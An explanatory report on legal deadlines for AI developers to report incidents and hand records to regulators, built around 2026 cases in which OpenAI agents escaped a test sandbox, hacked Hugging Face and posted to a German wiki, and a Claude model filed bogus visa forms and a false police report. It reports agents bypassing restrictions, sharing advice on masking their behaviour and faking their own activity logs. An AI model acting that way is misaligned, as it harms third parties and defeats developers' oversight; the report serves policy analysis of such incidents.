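# Fixed deadlines for AI developers to hand over records in safety incident investigations

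## How regulators get records after an AI incident

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, or nearly does, its developer holds most of the evidence, including records of what the system did, the settings it ran under and the messages staff exchanged at the time. Officials depend on the company for nearly all the evidence they need to determine whether it broke the law or whether the incident could happen again. Laws in Europe and the United States therefore let authorities compel developers to report certain incidents and hand over records, generally by a deadline.

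### Two kinds of time limit

A reporting clock is a time limit for reporting incidents that a law or code sets in advance for every developer it covers. It starts when the developer learns of an incident and runs for hours or days, depending on the rule. This system relies on the developer to notice the event, decide that the law covers it, and send the report, often before any official knows about it.

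A regulator sets a production deadline after it hears of an incident or suspects one. It writes to a particular company, names the records or access it wants, and sets the day by which the company must supply them. Production, the legal term for handing over documents, gives investigators the underlying records. They can use these to check the developer's report, which is its own account of events and may be short.

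A reporting deadline never begins to run if the developer overlooks an incident or judges it too minor to report, and there may be nobody in a position to complain. A regulator will know by the next day if a developer misses a deadline to produce records. But the regulator can set that deadline only after learning enough to know what to ask for, and by then weeks may have passed.

### From the breach to the lawsuits

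Both limits applied in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models were working as agents, able to carry out long chains of actions on computers without a person directing each step. They escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026).

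The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, according to the chronology in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of its infrastructure. OpenAI had not yet identified its own models as the source. Its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

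Where a reporting deadline applies, the time runs from detection to report, and this case shows how hard it can be to say when it starts. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, but the people in charge of it did not understand what the earlier signs meant. A fifteen-day legal deadline would fall on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, if counted from 5 July, and on 4 August if counted from 20 July. It would have passed before the break-in began if counted from late May.

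California's SB 53, a 2025 law, gives frontier developers (those building the most capable models) 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The hack did not trigger that deadline. An official from the office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The law covers a limited set of events outside evaluations, and the hack happened during an evaluation. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, whose Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, both briefed the European Commission before they disclosed the incidents publicly, Commission officials said in a report by The Indian Express.

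An internal review had begun by then, but no authority had set a deadline for it. Within three days of the disclosure, AI executives were calling for more detail, and OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report once the review was complete, according to Fortune (2026). The report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure. The nonprofit evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research published their own study of the models' behaviour on the same day.

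On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general (the chief legal officers of their states) asked OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of material and to stop the type of test that had led to the breach (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Their letter set no deadline for handing over any records.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office, one of the fifteen, set the first clear production deadline. On 20 August it issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), an order to bring documents, which required OpenAI to answer sixteen requests by 10:00 on Monday 14 September. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) explains that the state wanted to know whether OpenAI's failure to keep its products safe had broken Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law. The deadline gave OpenAI 25 days and fell 55 days after the first public disclosure.

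The European Commission's AI Office followed on 29 August with its first formal requests for information to AI developers, each of which must state a deadline for the reply, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI sixteen questions and a demand for documents, all due by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month, which the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office did not publish a reply deadline, according to Infobae, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI met it. In mid-October, the Federal Trade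 Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents on security incidents and safeguards from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

A production deadline sets how long a developer has to answer such a demand, but the answer can be incomplete even if the developer doesn't refuse. Two days after Alabama's deadline, the state's chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, said in a television interview that it "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, *Katherine Robertson*, 2026). She also said that her office had been in contact with the company. In November Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, said that the incident reports received gave no overall view and that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. The European Commission therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic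 more specific questions while it was still analysing the answers to its first requests (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

Any penalties come last. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in mid-October under consumer protection laws, Engadget reported, and California sued on 16 November. Bonta alleged that OpenAI had failed to secure and monitor its tests, and called the breach one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In early December the Commission was still assessing replies, and Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. These cases concern how the companies ran their tests, and sanctions for late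 or missing records are separate.

### The records investigators want

Run logs are usually the most important records. A run log is the stored record of one session or test: the instructions the model received, the output it gave and the actions it took. Investigators can use it to put events in order and see how long warning signs were present before anyone acted. Members of the US House of Representatives complained in a letter from the Office of Representative Casar that OpenAI had published an account of the breach without the logs. Investigators also need to check run logs against a second source, such as the victim's logs. Mission Local reported that METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity records.

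A saved copy of the exact model version lets investigators establish which system acted, since developers change their models constantly and a later version may behave differently. Test settings show which safeguards the developer had switched off and what it had allowed the model to access, so investigators can tell whether a barrier failed or was never there. In this case, OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

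Safety assessments written before the test show what the developer thought might go wrong, and so whether it could have foreseen the harm. Internal messages show who knew what, and when. Alabama made a broad request for this kind of information, asking OpenAI to identify everyone who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

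Access to the model itself lets investigators run it again under conditions they choose and check whether the behaviour recurs. Stored records cover only what the model did while somebody was recording. In Europe, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model if the written information proves insufficient, according to Mondaq.

### Why the two sides disagree about timing

Investigators worry first that evidence will disappear. In their August letter, the attorneys general warned OpenAI that failing to preserve material could bring "spoliation sanctions", the penalties courts impose for losing or destroying evidence. Evidence can be lost without bad faith. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt an affected system and in doing so wiped the messages that agents had been leaving for one another there. Some record survived, since OpenAI's August chronology includes a message from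 12 May. The rebuild was a sensible step to contain the problem, but it removed evidence from a live system two weeks before OpenAI understood what that evidence meant.

They also worry that a company left to set its own schedule will choose what to show. Hawley said that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). The outside study by METR and Redwood Research gives this concern some support. Mission Local reported that the study covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and that the researchers agreed at the company's request not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. Their findings on the models' behaviour may be sound, but they cannot establish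 what the company knew and what it did about it, which is what most regulators are asking.

Developers reply that early answers are often wrong, and OpenAI's own statements support this. When it first disclosed the breach on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later it explained that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and added that the agents had used accounts on four other services. A sworn answer due in the first week could well have contained the same mistake, with legal consequences. But the update reached the public within seven days because OpenAI had made an early statement and then corrected it. The example is at least as good an argument for dated answers that a company may amend as it is for waiting for the final report.

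Secrecy is a harder problem. A full account of a break-in can describe weaknesses that other attackers could use, and the related files may contain trade secrets. Alabama asked for all materials on OpenAI's unreleased model, which, read literally, covers almost everything the company has on it. California's legislature responded to the risk by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law. It also told officials to weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing reports on, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. These protections make it easier to report candidly to the state, but they also keep the reports from the public.

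Producing records also takes engineers' time, and those who can find and interpret the right logs are often the same people who are trying to contain the incident. By the end of September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of training and test data for more. Infobae reported that the search used some 7,000 graphics processors, cost over $500,000 a day and might take months. This was OpenAI's own review, and answering a subpoena could cost far less. But some demands depend on the results of such a review. Alabama gave OpenAI until 14 September to hand over all documents on every other intrusion by its models, and two weeks after that date the company was still trying to find out how many there had been.

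## Incident reports due within hours or days of discovery

If California's 15-day rule had covered the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's report to California would have been due at least 16 days before Alabama issued its subpoena. But a reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the event, and hardly any of the incidents that came to light in 2026 clearly fell under a law that sets one.

### The clocks in California and New York

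California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must also tell an authority suited to the danger, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the statute's text on CounselStack, both deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", so an alarming event outside that definition triggers neither.

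ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of event that meet that definition. Three involve harm that has already happened: someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this causes death or injury; a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury; or a catastrophic risk comes about, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury: a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

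*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies this definition to the Hugging Face breach and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Nobody had died or been injured, so deception was the only remaining ground for such a duty. The paper considers the evidence of deception ambiguous, because the agents had bypassed restrictions but might simply have used every means they had to solve the task. It was written in July, before METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity records, a finding that makes deception easier to show.

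SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out the deception itself, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI probably still had no duty to report, because of the law's requirement about catastrophe. The breach did limited financial damage, and a regulator would have to argue that it pointed to a materially greater risk of mass death or a billion-dollar loss.

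Even when an incident must be reported, California's form requires little detail. It has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders needed to know about the Hugging Face breach, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long detection took, and whether OpenAI had seen similar events before. A developer could complete all four parts of the form without answering any of these questions, and officials would still have to demand records separately.

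New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and she signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An incident report has the same four parts as in California, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

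New York and Illinois (in SB 315) both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. A repeat of the Hugging Face breach in 2027 would therefore meet the same obstacle under New York's law as under California's, and New York's shorter deadline would make no difference. New York's advantage may instead come from its regulator, the Department of Financial Services. The amendments give the department broad power to make and enforce rules, so it may be able to settle some disputed points without a new statute.

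### The European clocks

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
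- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed all of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadlines seem to depend more on how quickly a harm can spread than on how grave it is, since signatories have twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach.

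A signatory's first report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. Until the incident is resolved, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports come much closer to what an investigator would want than California's form does. A company that has not signed the code still has the Article 55 duty, but can argue about what counts as undue delay.

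Article 73 of the Act sets separate deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applicants. Providers must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. They must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The EU first planned to apply its high-risk rules from August 2026 but has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so Article 73 has little to apply to before those dates.

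| Rule | Trigger | Clock starts | Time allowed | Recipient | First report | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | Developer discovers it | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority | Date, why it qualifies, short statement, any internal use | Optional amended report |
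| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | Accounts differ: reasonable belief or determination | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Same four items | Department can make further rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Not defined | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | No fixed dates |
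| EU code of practice (signatories only) | Serious incident involving the company's model | Company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response | Update every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk rules from December 2027) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider, or in some cases the user organisation, becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | May be incomplete | Complete report later |

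### What counts as discovery

In the 2026 cases, changing when the reporting period started would have moved the due date by weeks, far more than changing its length from 72 hours to 15 days, though lawmakers argue mostly about the length.

California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident". That could mean discovering the event, or discovering that the event meets the legal definition. The second can come long after the first, because a company may need weeks of work to establish whether a model was deceptive or whether a breach shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce this kind of information, so it makes little sense to require it first.

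Under the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, developers had 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. A company could not delay the deadline by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), the deal between the governor and lawmakers started the clock later, at the developer's "determination" that a critical safety incident had occurred. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring a report only when a risk assessment calls for one rewards companies for skipping the assessment or doing it badly. Starting the clock at determination creates a similar incentive to put off or avoid the determination, since the company controls when it makes one.

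The European code counts the deadline from when a signatory becomes aware that its own model was involved. This is sensible for cases like Hugging Face, where the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Awareness of a reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm is enough.

OpenAI's dates show how much a report's due date depends on how the law defines discovery. Counted from 20 July, when its staff made the connection to Hugging Face, a 72-hour report would be due on 23 July and a five-day report on 25 July. But under a reasonable-belief test, a regulator could argue that the company had enough facts to know its agents had escaped by 5 July, when it opened a security incident. A 72-hour report would then have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. This earlier deadline would apply only if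 the escape itself were reportable, which under present law it almost certainly was not. If it had been, a report by that deadline would have warned officials before the attack on Hugging Face.

SB 53 also refers to what "a frontier developer" discovers without specifying whether that means an engineer, the security team, the lawyers or the chief executive. OpenAI's technical report, for example, described several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). From late May onwards, relevant facts were spread among employees who had not put them together.

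American rules on breaches of health records treat an organisation as having discovered a breach on the first day that any member of its workforce or any agent of it, other than the person who committed the breach, knew of it or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. This removes the advantage of keeping bad news from senior staff. A similar rule would be harsh on AI developers, whose engineers see odd model behaviour all the time and cannot refer every instance to a lawyer. But it would also push developers to connect reports from different teams sooner, and OpenAI's failure to do that is a large part of why it recognised the July attack so late.

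### The German wiki

From 11 May to 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a dormant German site for programmers, as a message board. They stored results, exchanged links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Other reports put the number of posts at about 18,000. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* explained that the agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it, and that they found a way round the restriction.

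Von Arx and Byrd found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. They recognised it by its speed, by user names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and by server logs that pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. They could do this because the wiki and its logs were public, and outsiders could not have found the activity if the agents had used a private server.

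The researchers published on Friday 4 September. That day, NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters story, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people told Reuters that legal advisers and others had resisted attempts to widen the internal investigation. OpenAI said that the claim about its lawyers was false, that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, and that it had disclosed relevant incidents. It publicly acknowledged the wiki incident on 5 September.

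On Monday 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, did not say when the company had informed the Commission, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. He said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

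Without a filing date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported promptly, but the press reports narrow the range. If officials had known for "weeks" by 4 September, they knew by about 21 August at the latest. A five-day deadline would then have fallen on 26 August and a fifteen-day deadline on 5 September, two days before the Commission confirmed that it had received the report. OpenAI could have filed well within either limit, or only after the story broke. The researchers also noticed repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees. If those visits came before executives heard about the wiki, and if an ordinary employee's knowledge counts, the company became aware earlier than the press reports suggest.

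None of these deadlines clearly applied. The wiki fits one part of California's definition better than the Hugging Face breach does, because the agents' messages included advice on bypassing OpenAI's restrictions and masking their behaviour, which looks like deception of the developer. But posting on a disused website hardly shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the case. New York's law has the same definition and was not yet in force. Article 73 would not have applied either, because a general-purpose agent under test is not a high-risk system under the Act.

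The European code comes closest. Some of the agents tried to exploit security flaws in the site, so an official could try to classify the episode as a cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. But the breach would have to be serious, and nobody stole anything or showed measurable damage. The fifteen-day category also requires serious harm. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code sets deadlines, but none for events in which models do something nobody intended and no concrete harm follows.

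Article 55 also has a gap for models that a company never sells, because its duties begin once a provider places a model on the market, as The Next Web noted. OpenAI described the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack as a research model it had never released, and neither it nor the Commission has said publicly whether the wiki agents ran on released models. The gap would not exclude the whole Hugging Face case, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and OpenAI did not describe that model as unreleased. But it could exempt the systems most likely to surprise their makers, which companies run internally first and sometimes with fewer safeguards. California's law is better drafted on this point because its incident form must record whether internal use was involved. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every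 three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

OpenAI filed a report anyway, perhaps out of caution. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that the company also said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, its term for unintended AI behaviour. OpenAI was right about the law, which is a fair defence against a charge of missing a deadline. But that does not explain why it kept quiet for weeks after a far more serious breach had led legislators and attorneys general to ask what else its agents had done.

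### Demands for "immediate" disclosure

The White House took a different approach in October 2026, after Anthropic told federal officials about incidents it had detected in late September. A Claude model under test had used the State Department's public form to submit one visa application in May and 19 in August. Claude had also sent the Philadelphia police a false murder report. The State Department processed none of the applications, and the model had not broken into its systems, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

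The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the body President Trump created to coordinate AI policy, responded that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the damage quickly. They called this a critical national security duty and warned they would not tolerate late reports. They also demanded "immediate and full transparency" from Anthropic with the affected organisations and the public. But they did not specify a deadline in hours, and TVN24, citing Axios, reported that the statement included no enforcement mechanism or penalty. Until then the administration had relied on self-regulation and voluntary commitments.

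The White House's demand for immediate disclosure covers more events than any of the statutes. A false tip and twenty bogus visa forms would not count as a critical safety incident in California and would be hard to describe as a serious incident in Europe, but officials plainly wanted to hear about such events. The demand's weakness is its vague timing. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October, less than two weeks after it detected the problem but about five months after the first application. It would have met a fifteen-day limit counted from detection and would probably have missed a five-day one. Whether it met the White House's demand depends on what "immediate" means, and a company's lawyers could defend almost any reading.

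OpenAI also faced a dispute in Australia over how long it took to report that its models had broken into government websites. As in Philadelphia, the affected organisation needed early notice for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, namely to check its systems and discard false records. SB 53 does little for such victims because it requires the developer to report to the state but not to the organisation its model attacked.

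### California's unseen reports and the 48-hour proposal

No SB 53 report on any of the 2026 incidents is publicly known. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the state has ruled out a report on the Hugging Face incident and that none of the summer's other escapes triggered the law either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

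The reports are exempt from the public records law, so outsiders have little means of finding out whether an incident was reported. Even the copies that reach legislators and the governor may have passages removed as trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but with the figures combined and the names removed, so readers of the first one will probably be unable to tell whether it includes a particular incident. A total of zero would still be informative, after a year in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' systems.

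A spokesperson for the state emergency office at first defended the high threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, since the office would otherwise receive many minor reports. But by late August OpenAI, which had once fought the law, was asking California to strengthen it, and on 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

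The recommendations published on 18 November would widen the range of reportable incidents and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Neither change is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting".

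Widening the definition of a reportable incident would have mattered more in 2026 than shortening the deadline. If California had only shortened the deadline, it would still have received no report about Hugging Face or the wiki. With a wider definition, a 48-hour report on Hugging Face would have been due on 22 July, the day after OpenAI told the public. But if OpenAI officials knew about the wiki incident by 21 August, California would have had a report by 23 August, almost two weeks before the company publicly acknowledged it.

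Arnold and Llerena argue that only the most severe incidents need a rapid response from law enforcement, and that many others, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have later deadlines so that staff can concentrate on containing the problem. Where a quick report would get in the way, they suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report once the incident is over. California's four-part form is short enough to serve as that notice, and a company that knows its agents have broken into someone else's systems can probably complete it in two days. But SB 53 doesn't require a fuller report afterwards, so a 48-hour limit alone would only get officials the same short form sooner.

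## European Union requests for documents and model access

The European Union obtains the records behind an incident report through the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to require developers to hand over documents by a date it chooses and, in some cases, to give it access to the model. EU law has detailed rules for calculating when a deadline falls, but very few on how much time a company should get.

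### From informal talks to a formal request

Developers of the most capable models have had to comply with the AI Act since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it against them. The AI Office spent that year holding technical compliance dialogues, in which developers explain how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* still describes these dialogues as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases the dialogues don't resolve. A dialogue has no legal deadline, so a developer may delay a formal demand for a long time by supplying a little more at each meeting.

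Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can formally request documentation about a model that the developer must already keep, such as risk assessments and incident records, and any additional information the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Existing documentation should be quick to send. Run logs and staff messages are more likely to count as additional information, and a company may need weeks to find and interpret them.

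The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, requires every request to state:

- its legal basis and purpose
- the information the company must supply
- the period for supplying it
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers

The company's lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains fully responsible for its contents. A short deadline is therefore risky even for a developer that can meet it, because a rushed answer may be incomplete. The AI Office's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request if it shows that it needs the information for its own work.

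### Different rules for models and AI systems

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are products or services that run on a model. GPT-5.6 Sol is a model, and ChatGPT is a system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, put the AI Office in sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model. The office also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. To get information about any of these systems, it can send a simple request or adopt a formal decision.

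| | Request about a model | Simple request about a system | Decision about a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must set a period for the reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company must answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Standard for any answer | Correct, complete, not misleading | Correct, not misleading | Correct, complete, not misleading |
| Must mention the right to court review | No | No | Yes |

A company can legally miss the deadline in a simple request, although it risks a fine if it replies and misleads the office. It must reply if the request concerns a model. Commission officials have described their 2026 safety requests in terms of duties on models, so the companies that received them had to answer.

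The office has some powers over systems that Articles 91 to 93 do not give it over models. It can order a company to retain all the data and documents the office considers necessary, and it can inspect business premises in the EU. If a research model never becomes part of a product, the office can demand its run logs, but it cannot use Articles 91 to 93 to make the company keep them while the office decides which to request.

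The amended Act also gives the office four months to say whether it will act when a national authority suspects that one of these systems breaks the law and asks the office to assess the matter. Article 91 sets no deadline for the office to act on a developer's reply.

### When the office can demand access to a model

If written information does not settle whether a developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* page also describes a route that does not require an earlier request for information. The office may evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate dangers at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel. After an escape, this could save weeks because the office would not have to receive an inadequate written reply before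 asking for access.

A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the period for providing access, and the fines for failing to provide it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets the practical rules. Under Article 2, the Commission's decision must specify the technical means of access, the components to be accessed and the time limit. It may also set minimum speeds, which prevents a company from meeting the deadline with a connection too slow for serious testing. The company must provide access "without undue delay" as well as within the time limit, so a developer that could provide access earlier may not wait until the deadline.

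The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and infrastructure, up to the level the developer's own employees have. Investigators with that access could try to recreate the conditions of OpenAI's hacking test, for which the company had reduced safeguards that ordinary customer access would normally include. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the investigators are doing.

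Outside experts may carry out the evaluation, but appointing them can take time. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer, including the one under investigation, in at least the previous 12 months, which may count against some of the people who know the models best. The developer can also raise concerns about an expert's independence. To save time, the Commission may draw up a list of experts in advance and choose from it without a new selection procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

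Even a binding deadline may not produce access if another government obstructs it. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model following US export control orders, and that an EU official accepted the same problem could arise again.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk in the EU if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

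### How the Commission sets and extends a date

The implementing regulation sets no fixed deadline for answering a request for information or opening a model to inspection. Article 13 requires the Commission to weigh the relevant facts, the law and the interests of everyone concerned, in particular the right to be heard and the need to keep the investigation moving. Within those limits, and those that EU courts have placed on information requests in other fields, the Commission could set a deadline of, for example, five or 50 days.

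After an AI incident, a developer that is still tracing what its agents did has a case for a later deadline, but other organisations may meanwhile have intruders in their systems without knowing it.

A developer that wants more time must ask before the deadline expires and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether those reasons are adequately supported and whether the delay could harm its investigation. OpenAI's search through 50 petabytes of data would be a good reason to extend a deadline for listing every incident its agents had caused, but not to delay handing over the run logs of the Hugging Face break-in, which the company had already analysed for its August report.

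Article 13 sets no maximum length for an extension and no date by which the Commission must answer a developer's request for one. It also does not suspend the original deadline while a request is pending, so a developer that asks on the last day may have to submit whatever it has.

### Counting a 14-day deadline

Suppose the Commission gives a developer 14 days from receipt of a request, and the request arrives on Friday 6 November 2026.

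The EU Council's *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) sets the EU's general rules for counting time. The day of the event that starts a period does not count, but weekends and public holidays do. If the last day falls on a weekend or a public holiday, the period runs to the end of the next working day. Under these rules alone, day 1 would be Saturday 7 November and the reply would be due on Friday 20 November.

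Article 12 of the implementing regulation follows the general rules, except that time begins to run on the next working day. Day 1 is therefore Monday 9 November. Day 14 falls on Sunday 22 November, so the deadline moves to the end of Monday 23 November.

| Request arrives | Day 1 | Day 14 | Reply due by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 5 November | Friday 6 November | Thursday 19 November | Thursday 19 November |
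| Friday 6 November | Monday 9 November | Sunday 22 November | Monday 23 November |
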